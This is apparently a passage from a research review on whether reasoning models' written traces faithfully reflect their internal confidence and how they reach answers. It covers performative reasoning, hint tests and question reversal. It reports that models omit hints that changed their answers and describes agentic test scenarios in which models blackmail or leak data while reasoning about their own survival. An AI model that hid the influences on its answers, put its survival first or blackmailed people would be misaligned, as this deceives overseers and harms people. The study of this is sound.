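Gemini 2.5 Flash scored decisiveness by rating how assertive each reasoning step sounds. Its prompt included rated examples, such as 0.689 for a sentence saying that someone "was probably born in Épinal" and 1 for "The answer is 100". The model's ratings correlated at 0.884 with people's ratings of hedges in short factual sentences, but only at 0.629 with their ratings of longer passages. A reasoning step can run to several sentences, so the lower figure is probably more relevant.

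They estimated internal confidence in three ways. The first, RCC, averages the probabilities of a step's tokens, using the model's activations to filter the tokens by their connection to the previous step. It also carries over some confidence from earlier steps. The second, DeepConf, measures how strongly the model's probability is concentrated on its first choice for each token. The third uses repeated samples.

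Gani and colleagues used *prefix-conditioned resampling*. They kept the question and all the steps before the one they were scoring, and had the model continue from there ten times, for up to 200 tokens each. A small model then judged whether the original step was consistent with each continuation. If it was consistent with seven of the ten, $C$ is 0.7. Sampling whole traces wouldn't work, because step 12 of one trace may have no counterpart in another. Resampling at each step takes a lot of compute, so they scored at most 20 steps per trace.

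All ten continuations start from the same earlier steps, including any mistakes in them, so the method measures whether the model would take the same step again from that point, but not whether it would reach that point again. One question asked where a character in a story would look for a logbook that a colleague had moved. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, wrongly answered with the logbook's new location after three steps, with a sampling confidence of 1. A smaller DeepSeek model took 147 steps and answered correctly, with a sampling confidence of 0.535.

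### How the scale of the estimate changes the verdict

The formula subtracts one number from another, so both must be on the same scale. Decisiveness has a scale based on how people rate hedges. DeepConf has no natural upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide its raw score by 8 and cap the result at 1. They chose 8 after looking at the range of scores in early experiments.

Suppose a trace has three steps with raw scores of 5.6, 7.2 and 7.2. The table shows the results with divisors of 8 and 10.

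| Step | Decisiveness | Confidence (÷ 8) | Faithfulness | Confidence (÷ 10) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

For the same model and text, changing the divisor from 8 to 10 lowers the average faithfulness only from 0.78 to 0.74. But step 2 goes from being the least faithful step to the most faithful, and the wording goes from expressing slightly less confidence, on average, than the model's internal confidence to expressing more.

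The choice of 8 also has odd consequences. For each token, the raw score is

$$-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\ln P_j ,$$

where $P_1,\dots,P_5$ are the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. If the model gives its first choice 99% and the next four 0.25% each, the raw score is about 4.8. Dividing by 8 gives a confidence of 0.60, although the model is almost certain of its next token. A divisor of 5 would give 0.96. So the result isn't a probability, and a difference of 0.2 between it and the decisiveness score doesn't have an obvious meaning.

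A high faithfulness score also doesn't show that a model's wording changes with its confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes an earlier version of the overall score, which averages faithfulness evenly over confidence levels from 0 to 1. It says that wording independent of confidence scores 0.5 and that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7. The 0.5 figure is correct for a model that always sounds completely certain, but a model whose wording is always rated 0.5 would score 0.75, because confidence levels spread evenly from 0 to 1 are on average 0.25 away from 0.5.

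Gani and colleagues average only over the range of confidence that a model uses, to avoid penalising it for never being very unsure. This makes constant wording look even better. A model whose confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 scores 0.9 if its wording always rates 0.8. A rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence is more informative here, because constant wording can't produce a high one and the divisor doesn't affect it (apart from the cap).

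### What the wording follows

Gani and colleagues applied the method to seven models on competition mathematics, expert questions, legal tasks and short stories that require reasoning. The table gives the average faithfulness of two of the models, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The other columns combine results across models, tasks and prompts.

| Estimate of confidence | Faithfulness, R1 8B | Faithfulness, QwQ-32B | Correlation with decisiveness, by step | Words less certain than estimate | Words more certain than estimate |
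|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.771 | 0.734 | 0.210 | 65% | 27% |
| DeepConf | 0.784 | 0.759 | 0.445 | 54% | 31% |
| Sampling | 0.660 | 0.674 | 0.163 | 46% | 45% |

For whole traces, decisiveness correlated with DeepConf at 0.631 but with sampling confidence at only 0.104, so how closely the wording appears to follow the model's confidence depends heavily on the measure used. The correlation with DeepConf may be higher partly because DeepConf is calculated from the probabilities of the same words that the judge rates. Stock phrases such as "the answer is" are easy to predict and sound decisive, whatever the model's confidence in the answer.

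The estimates can also disagree about a single trace. QwQ-32B had to decide whether a sentence about powers of attorney overruled an earlier legal decision, and it correctly answered "no" after some hesitation. The trace's average decisiveness was 0.565, and its faithfulness was 0.870 with DeepConf, 0.747 with RCC and 0.615 with sampling. When resampled, the model kept taking similar steps, even though the steps contained doubts.

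According to both RCC and DeepConf, models understated their confidence more often than they overstated it. This is unexpected because models are often overconfident about their answers, but the result depends on the scales used. A model can also sound less certain than its internal confidence and still be much more certain than the facts justify.

### Sounding cautious after training on reasoning traces

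To study the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained to imitate traces written by DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the average decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.804 to 0.463 after this training. Its internal confidence rose from 0.841 to 0.888 according to RCC, and from 0.739 to 0.787 according to DeepConf. The model's wording therefore became far more cautious without a drop in confidence on either measure, and its faithfulness, measured with RCC, fell from 0.821 to 0.529.

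Qwen2.5-7B changed in a similar way. The decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.959 to 0.584, while its internal confidence barely changed as measured by RCC and fell much less as measured by DeepConf, from 0.909 to 0.822. The models probably learned to write "wait" and "maybe" where R1 tends to write them. R1's hesitations might reflect its own difficulties, but a model that copies its style has different difficulties.

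Part of the fall in decisiveness may come from the scoring. The trained Llama model's traces had a median of about 7,300 tokens, compared with 800 before training, and a longer trace can contain more questions and plans. The judge's prompt gives one question, "Are you open to changing your view?", a score of 0.011. A step such as "Should I try the other formula?" could therefore lower the average considerably without expressing any doubt about an answer.

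Training on traces doesn't always make wording less faithful. Gani and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B with a version built from the same base model and trained on R1's traces. On Humanity's Last Exam, the R1-trained version scored higher on faithfulness with DeepConf, at 0.785 against 0.546. It sounded more decisive than Qwen3-8B and had lower internal confidence, which brought its wording and internal confidence closer together.

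Two prompts asking for honest wording did not noticeably change average faithfulness under any of the three estimates, although similar prompts had helped models without reasoning traces. The first asked the model to express its uncertainty "based solely on your OWN perception". The second added a claim that the model was precisely aware of its uncertainty and a list of phrases with numerical values, such as 0.51 for "about even". The second prompt also raised the 8-billion-parameter R1 model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 62.8% to 77.2%.

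### When the answer comes before the deliberation

*Reasoning Theater* compares the text with the model's choice of answer instead of scoring how certain each step sounds. It studies *performative reasoning*, in which a model has already settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. It tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on four-option questions from a corrected version of MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA.

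At many points along each trace, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

- An *attention probe* used activations from all the tokens so far. Unlike a simple linear probe on one token, it learns which tokens to give more weight.
- For a forced answer, the researchers started the answer for the model so that the next token had to be a letter, and read the probabilities of the four letters.
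- A text-only reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the question and the trace so far. Its instructions were to say which answer the model was leaning towards without solving the question itself, and to reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

On R1's MMLU traces, the best attention probe reached 88% accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace. A linear probe on single tokens reached 32%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%, which is about chance. The random-label test is a weak control because random labels contain nothing that could help with new questions. Forced answers are better evidence because they need no training and gave similar results.

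On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, while the reader could identify the answer only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started low and improved together. To measure this difference, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and compared the slopes. The *performativity rate* is the average difference in slope. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 85% to 100% and the reader's from 10% to 100%, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.90, so the rate is 0.75.

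| Model and comparison | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and reader | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer and reader | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, probe and reader | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS, forced answer and reader | 0.334 | 0.185 |

R1's reasoning was therefore far more performative on the easier questions. GPT-OSS showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Similarly, on MMLU, smaller versions of R1 settled on their answers later, presumably because the questions were harder for them.

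The rate can be near zero even when the text and the internal state disagree. If the probe were always 30 percentage points ahead of the reader, for example, the slopes would be equal and the rate would be zero. The result also depends on the reader's instructions. The reader was told to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, so some of its delay comes from that instruction rather than from a lack of evidence in the text.

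The probe also predicts only which option the model will eventually choose, not whether that option is right. Someone guessing in an exam may know they will choose B and still think B has only a 40% chance of being correct, so they could truthfully write "I'm not sure about this". Even when the probe is at 95%, hesitant words in the trace could still reflect doubt about whether the model's choice is correct.

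The plain-language version of *Reasoning Theater* says that it is not accusing models of deception. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct answers, and a trace can lead to a correct answer without showing when the model settled on it. Continuing to reason can even make sense for a model that is already fairly confident, because it might still find a mistake.

### Two traces from DeepSeek-R1

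One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% as soon as the prompt ended. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence didn't change. This looks like performative reasoning, at least in the sense that none of the text affected the choice.

Another question was about the output of `print tuple[0]` in Python 3. In Python 2 this prints the first item of the tuple, but in Python 3 `print` needs parentheses. The probe's top answer was B, the Python 2 answer, and its confidence in B rose to 90% as R1 considered the options. At step 38, R1 turned to the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's top answer changed to C at about the same time.

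The Python trace also shows why high confidence shouldn't be treated as a final decision. If a developer had stopped the model when the probe reached 90%, the model would have given the Python 2 answer. Such cases seem uncommon. When the researchers stopped R1 at 95% confidence and used the probe's answer, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, they saved 33% with no loss of accuracy.

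### Locating the point of commitment

Forced answers can show more precisely when a model commits to an answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of a trace and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. In traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so commitment was usually abrupt. That model committed after 43–68% of the tokens in its traces, depending on the set of questions, while Google's Gemma 4 26B committed after only 13–23%.

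Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task, whereas *Reasoning Theater* emphasises difficulty. They may disagree partly because Scalena and colleagues excluded all traces for questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning. We would expect the most performative reasoning on these questions, which are more common in easy question sets. Scalena and colleagues' own results also show some effect of difficulty, since gpt-oss-20b's traces were more than twice as long when it considered one or more confident wrong guesses before settling on its final answer.

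A single forced answer can be misleading. In an example from *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026), a model working on a mathematics problem gave a forced answer of 998 at step 3 with a confidence of 0.91. After step 4 it corrected an omission, and the forced answer changed to 1997/2 and stayed there. The paper's method therefore looks for an answer that stays the same over several steps.

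*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) places commitment at the first point where the forced answer is correct, and counts everything after it as performative. If a model guesses the right answer, abandons it and later reaches it through sound reasoning, this definition counts that reasoning as performative. It also finds no commitment in a trace where the forced answer is never correct, even if the model was committed to a wrong answer from the start.

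Parekh and Goyal usefully distinguish three kinds of faithfulness. Temporal faithfulness concerns whether the model keeps writing after its answer is available. Logical faithfulness concerns whether the stated reasons support the answer, and causal faithfulness concerns whether the written steps produced it. For example, a valid proof followed by a page of repetition is logically but not temporally faithful.

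Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured timing without forcing the model to answer. They read the probability of the correct answer from the model's intermediate layers and checked whether it had passed 30% at the same time as the correct answer appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the two agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, with agreement ranging from 4% to 92% depending on the benchmark. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the model was still writing but the internal probability had almost stopped changing.

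Their measure tracks the correct answer, not the model's final answer. If a model never finds the correct answer, either internally or in writing, the two signals agree at every step. High agreement can therefore mean either that a trace accurately reflects the model's progress or that the model made no progress.

Forcing an answer also makes the model choose when it might have kept reasoning. Scalena and colleagues point out that the text after commitment could still have a function, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with later questions. Their method shows only that this text doesn't change the answer the model gives when stopped.

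### Whether "wait" means doubt

Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "wait", "hmm" or "let me reconsider". If they do this only when they are unsure, a reader could treat the interruptions as evidence of real doubt. *Reasoning Theater* supports this, reporting in its abstract that such interruptions occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

The relationship in the data is weaker. The researchers used Gemini to mark every step in which R1 backtracked, had a sudden realisation or reconsidered. In 215 of the 522 MMLU traces, the probe's reading never fell below 90%, and the researchers compared these traces with the other 307.

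| Marked moments per step | High-confidence traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.020 | 0.045 |

These moments were a little more than twice as frequent in the less confident traces. For GPT-OSS the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. R1's rate over all traces was 0.038 per step, which implies that roughly 15% of its marked moments were in high-confidence traces, too many for "almost exclusively" to be accurate. The less confident group would also include traces without large shifts in belief, such as one in which the probe stayed at 85% throughout.

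The timing is even less clear. The researchers checked whether a marked moment, such as a reconsideration, followed within ten steps of a change of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's top probability. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after such a shift as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond they weren't, and GPT-OSS showed another pattern. Changing the window or the threshold altered the results substantially. So frequent reconsidering is some evidence that a model is unsure about a question, but a particular "wait" doesn't show that its preferred answer has just changed or is about to.

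Scalena and colleagues tested this with forced answers and reached a similar conclusion. They counted sentences beginning with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" before and after the model committed to an answer. The frequencies were broadly similar, and no marker shifted consistently in all three models. A reader therefore can't tell from "wait" alone whether the model has already committed to an answer.

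Backtracking may be more useful for comparing whole traces. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) analyses 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for 60 competition mathematics problems. Incorrect traces contained more revisions and more late bursts of revision than correct ones at the same relative point. Difficult problems could cause both the revisions and the errors, but the pattern can still help identify answers that need checking. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) turns the ratio of hedging to checking in a trace into an uncertainty score. Models hedge in different words, so the method needs a separate vocabulary for each model.

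Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found that much backtracking leads back to the same answer. They studied three 32-billion-parameter models and marked each sentence in which a model arrived at an answer and could have stopped. In 84–89% of the traces, the model proposed only one answer, but it did so five to nine times on average. A word such as "wait" or "but" followed at least half of the proposals before the last.

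To see whether confidence influences this behaviour, the researchers interrupted the model after each proposal and had it rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with whether the model then stopped. The researchers then took the average difference in activations between high and low ratings and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations at a proposal. Adding it made the next word 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to begin a backtrack, and subtracting it made the next word 36 to 42 points more likely to do so. When they added a smaller amount for the rest of the trace, the models on average made about four fewer proposals and wrote 1,323 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy.

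This is better evidence of a link between confidence and backtracking than the frequencies in *Reasoning Theater*, because the researchers changed confidence and observed the effect on backtracking. A second direction, which separated final proposals from earlier ones, changed backtracking about as much as the confidence direction did but had little effect on the confidence ratings. So the confidence direction doesn't only control how often the model writes words like "wait".

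However, an intervention can change behaviour through a signal that normally has little influence on it. Without any intervention, the confidence signal correlated with stopping in two of the models, at 0.49 and 0.64, but not in the third, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Cheng and colleagues noticed that models sometimes stop without sounding confident, with a remark such as "Given how much time I have spent". Stopping therefore isn't a reliable sign that a model has resolved its uncertainty.

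## Changing the question or the reasoning to see what the answer depends on

Most of the comparisons between a trace and a model's internal confidence are correlations, which can't show what an answer depends on. For example, a hard question could cause both a hesitant trace and a wrong answer without the hesitation affecting the answer. To find out what the answer depends on, researchers need to change one thing, keep everything else the same and see whether the answer changes.

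The table lists four ways to do this, in order of how much access they require. Anyone can add a hint or reverse a question. The other two require editing a trace and having the model continue from the edited version, which many commercial services don't allow.

| Change | What counts as a pass | Control | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a hint | The trace mentions a hint that changed the answer | Repeated runs without the hint | The trace left out an influence |
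| Reverse the question | The answer reverses too | Many samples, and questions with only one reading | The stated reasons don't follow one stable rule |
| Cut off or corrupt the reasoning | The answer changes | An edit that keeps the meaning | The model didn't need the text, or it repaired the damage |
| Resample a step | The mix of final answers changes | Samples with the original step left in | The step made little difference at that point |

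### Adding a hint

In the hint test, as in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, researchers introduce a known influence and check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues applied this idea to step-by-step reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations didn't mention the bias.

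In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on reasoning models. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, while others presented the answer as information obtained through unauthorised access to a system. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the unauthorised-access hints, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't simply being brief.

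Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The rate at which models mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed, and the judging criteria differed. A single percentage therefore reflects the hints and the judge as well as the model.

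The share of traces that pass can depend heavily on how they are judged. Young scored the same 10,276 traces in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each trace's reasoning depended on the hint, and passed 69.7% of them. The second method passed any trace containing a phrase such as "professor believes" and sent the rest to a panel of models, passing 82.6% overall. For the professor hints alone, the two rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. Mentioning the professor doesn't necessarily amount to acknowledging the hint's influence, because a trace can mention the professor and still present an apparently independent argument for the professor's answer.

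Answers can also change by chance. Suppose a model picks option B 20% of the time without a hint and 50% of the time with one. If researchers compare one run without the hint to one run with it, they will see a switch to B in $0.8\times 0.5=40\%$ of cases, but they would see one in $0.8\times 0.2=16\%$ of cases even if the hint did nothing. When the switch is due to chance, a trace that leaves out the hint may be accurate. Young compared single runs at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness. Even then, adding any sentence to a prompt can change an answer, so an irrelevant sentence of similar length would be a useful control.

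A trace that fails the hint test may still contain steps that affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, took traces from three small models that had failed the test and replaced each trace with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer for more than 20% of the traces, and in one setting for 60%. In those cases the answer depended on the text, although the text didn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava call such traces incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short explanation can't list everything that affects an answer.

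They also sampled many traces for each question. With a professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint was close to 0.9. Someone who read only one trace could still usually miss it, because if each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one in 16 would do so 89% of the time. With two less conspicuous kinds of hint, sampling more traces hardly raised the chance of a mention.

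Users who see only the final answer learn even less. Young used a keyword search and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this systematic suppression, but a final answer is usually a short summary and could omit the hint for that reason alone.

### Reversing the question

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without adding misleading cues to the prompt. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The right answer to one is yes and to the other no, but the models sometimes argued coherently for yes to both or no to both.

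One pair of questions compares the Ajay River, in India, with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked each question 200 times.

| Question | Right answer | Replies of "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Ajay River south of the Salar de Arizaro? | No | 198 (99%) |
| Is the Salar de Arizaro south of the Ajay River? | Yes | 126 (63%) |

In a reply to the first question, the model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, so the river can't be further south. By the same argument, the answer to the second question is "yes," but the model instead argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might convince someone who saw only that one. A user who asked each question once would get "no" to both $0.99\times 0.63\approx 62\%$ of the time.

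Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 general-purpose models on 4,834 pairs, with ten replies to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of that type, and its answers to the question with lower accuracy had to lean the same way. In the example, accuracy is 99% on one question and at most 37% on the other, a difference of at least 62 points.

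These conditions are needed because, with only ten replies per question, large differences can arise by chance. A model that answered yes or no at random with equal probability would reach the 50-point difference on about 4% of pairs, though it wouldn't lean consistently towards either answer. As a further check, the researchers drew many more replies from the eight models with the lowest rates, and an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the conditions.

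GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13%, compared with 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The lowest rates are hard to interpret because about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous after filtering, by Arcuschin and colleagues' estimate, and answering no to both questions in an ambiguous pair may be reasonable.

A larger thinking budget slightly raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate. With 1,024 tokens, at least one of its ten replies was "unknown" on 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and on some questions the model made up reasons for a definite answer where it had appropriately declined to give one with the smaller budget.

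A failed reversal test shows that no single rule produced both answers, but it doesn't show how the model reached them. The wording of a question might affect which facts the model recalls, and the written reasoning might then accurately describe how the model used those facts. This explanation could cover many cases, because among models with enough flagged pairs to compare, a median of 52% of those pairs had inconsistent facts but no change of argument. In another 18%, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. Arcuschin and colleagues also found that probes could partly detect the bias before the reasoning began. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a model can answer both questions consistently and still give reasons that didn't produce its answers.

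### When a document changes the answer

A document that contradicts what a model has learned can also change its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight model versions on 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. In one condition, the conversation included the model's own answer followed by a source that contradicted it. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The model wrote its reasoning, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and then answered.

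For 71 combinations of model and question, the model followed the document in one of these conditions and rejected it in the other. The reasoning barely changed. The average similarity between the two pieces of reasoning was 0.784 for these pairs, compared with 0.817 when the two answers agreed and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted in one reply that Tsutomu Seki was a politician and denied it in the other. Both replies described him as a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, and gave a confidence of 4.

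GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning was reliably less similar when its answer changed, and that result comes from just 12 pairs. The similarity scores probably understate the differences because they compare the overall meaning of two passages. "This fits what I know" and "this doesn't fit what I know" can score as very similar even though they support opposite answers.

Stated confidence was more widely related to the decision. In six of the eight versions, lower confidence went with following the document, although the correlations were weak (−0.16 to −0.23). For the two versions of Claude, the correlation was about zero. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to Claude confidently following documents when told to use its own knowledge. But Claude's correlation was −0.59 on the obscure questions, even with that condition included. The overall figure is more likely near zero because it also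 includes replies to a prompt that told the model to answer only from the document. Models nearly always complied, and their confidence then referred to what the document said.

Jeripity Venkata recommends monitoring a model's confidence instead of its arguments. On obscure questions, stated confidence predicted whether the model had known the fact beforehand, but the correlation of 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation, is too weak to decide which individual answers to trust.

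### Cutting off and corrupting the reasoning

A hint or a document changes what the model reads before it starts reasoning, so researchers have to edit the trace to test the reasoning itself. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) did this using forced answers. The paper describes reasoning as post-hoc if it is written after the answer has stopped changing, but notes that such reasoning can still be faithful, since someone can accurately describe how they reached a conclusion after reaching it.

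Researchers can also insert a mistake into the reasoning, or replace the reasoning with meaningless filler to check whether the model only needed the extra computation. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) applied these tests in many languages. Across languages, a model's confidence correlated fairly strongly with how much its answers depended on the reasoning, with an average absolute correlation of 0.47. Within a language, the correlation fell to 0.06, so a model's confidence in a particular answer is a poor guide to whether it needed the reasoning.

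If a model can correct itself, an unchanged answer after an edit to its reasoning is hard to interpret. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited reasoning traces from nine open reasoning models, starting with 600 competition mathematics problems that all nine had solved. They made seven kinds of edit at five points in each trace, including inserting a wrong step, an invented fact, random characters or a passage from Wikipedia, and paraphrasing everything so far. Each model then continued each edited trace eight times. In most settings, most of the eight continuations were still correct for nearly all problems.

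The models still responded to what was in their traces. After the researchers inserted a false statement about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the original equation. In unedited traces, 15% of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. The share rose sharply after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences. Doubt was also slightly more common in traces that reached the right answer. Goel and colleagues, by contrast, found that smaller models hardly ever expressed doubt after a corrupted step in arithmetic.

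Phrases that express doubt don't necessarily mean the model has found a mistake. The same model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and carried on when the inserted step was correct but came from another model. It may have been reacting to the other model's unfamiliar style.

The paraphrase was meant as a harmless control, but it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit. Only 7% of sentences in the rewritten text expressed doubt, which is fewer than usual, and the models continued in the same assured style, expressing doubt in 8% of their sentences. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover and that removing it makes them stop too early. The second conclusion doesn't hold for every model, since the paraphrase shortened the traces of seven models but made those of the other two more than three times as long.

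They also tested the effect of doubt directly, by adding "Wait" after each edit on a set of logic problems. When the edit had introduced an unrelated topic early in the trace, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems where most continuations were correct by 20.5 percentage points. When the edit had introduced a wrong step, the gain was less than one point. "Wait" seems to help a model return to the problem more than it helps it detect an error, although the models already recovered from most wrong steps without it.

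### Resampling a step

An edit written by a researcher may also have little effect because the model would never have written it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by resampling from a chosen sentence. Gani and colleagues did the same to estimate confidence, but *Thought Branches* lets the model continue to an answer. It then compares the answers the model reaches after writing a different sentence with those from traces that keep the original.

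They tried both methods on scenarios in which a model, acting as an agent, may blackmail someone or leak private information. Sentences that the researchers wrote to discourage this had little effect. Sentences with the same meaning, picked from the model's own resampled text, had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. So a handwritten edit that leaves the answer unchanged is only weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't matter.

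A removed idea can also return a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly until the idea is absent from the rest of the trace, then measure how much the distribution of outcomes has changed:

$$D=\sum_a P_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{without}}(a)}{P_{\text{with}}(a)} .$$

If a model chooses an option 80% of the time with a sentence and 50% without it, $D$ is 0.22. For sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", $D$ was only about 0.001 to 0.003, which with two options would be a change from 80% to about 78%. These sentences were also easy to remove. The models' stated concern for their own survival therefore seems to have had little effect on the blackmail, while sentences that set out the plan had a larger one.

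*Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling to show that sentences about planning and managing uncertainty influenced the answer more than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. Expressions of doubt about the approach can therefore strongly affect the answer, even though the word "wait" alone is a poor sign of whether the model has already chosen one.

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study hints that a trace doesn't mention. They asked a small version of DeepSeek-R1 each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, to control for chance in a way that single runs can't. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each one, they took a trace that had reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and placed its opening sentences after the same question with no hint.

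The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the trace was included, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. So the written reasoning helped produce the answer, but it was biased in a way readers couldn't see.

### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

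All these tests look for failures, and they find fewer as models get better at resisting hints and avoiding contradictions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its other answers. For example, if a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of a patient's age, that explanation should help an observer predict its answer for a younger patient.

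They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, employment, income and moral dilemmas. Five other models saw the answer to one case and predicted the answer to the other, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{with}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}} .$$

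If explanations raised accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain would be $9/30=30\%$. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. No explanation could achieve a 100% gain, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. For two models, Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest possible gain by sampling many answers to each question. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved a gain of 36% out of a possible 78%, and Gemma 3 27B's achieved 35% out of a possible 91%.

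Between 5% and 15% of the time, depending on the model, an explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

As a control, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family and from 35.0% to 33.2% for Gemma 3. Most of the benefit therefore came from any sensible explanation for the answer. The models' own explanations added a further 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family.

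These results are compatible with the failures other researchers found. An explanation can mention the right factors often enough to improve predictions and still omit a decisive one in a particular case. It could also improve predictions by correctly describing the model's habits, without having produced the answer. In a preliminary analysis, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations tended to help more when the model's stated confidence was higher, which is a reason to test explanations and confidence together.

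### Removing the evidence for a confident answer

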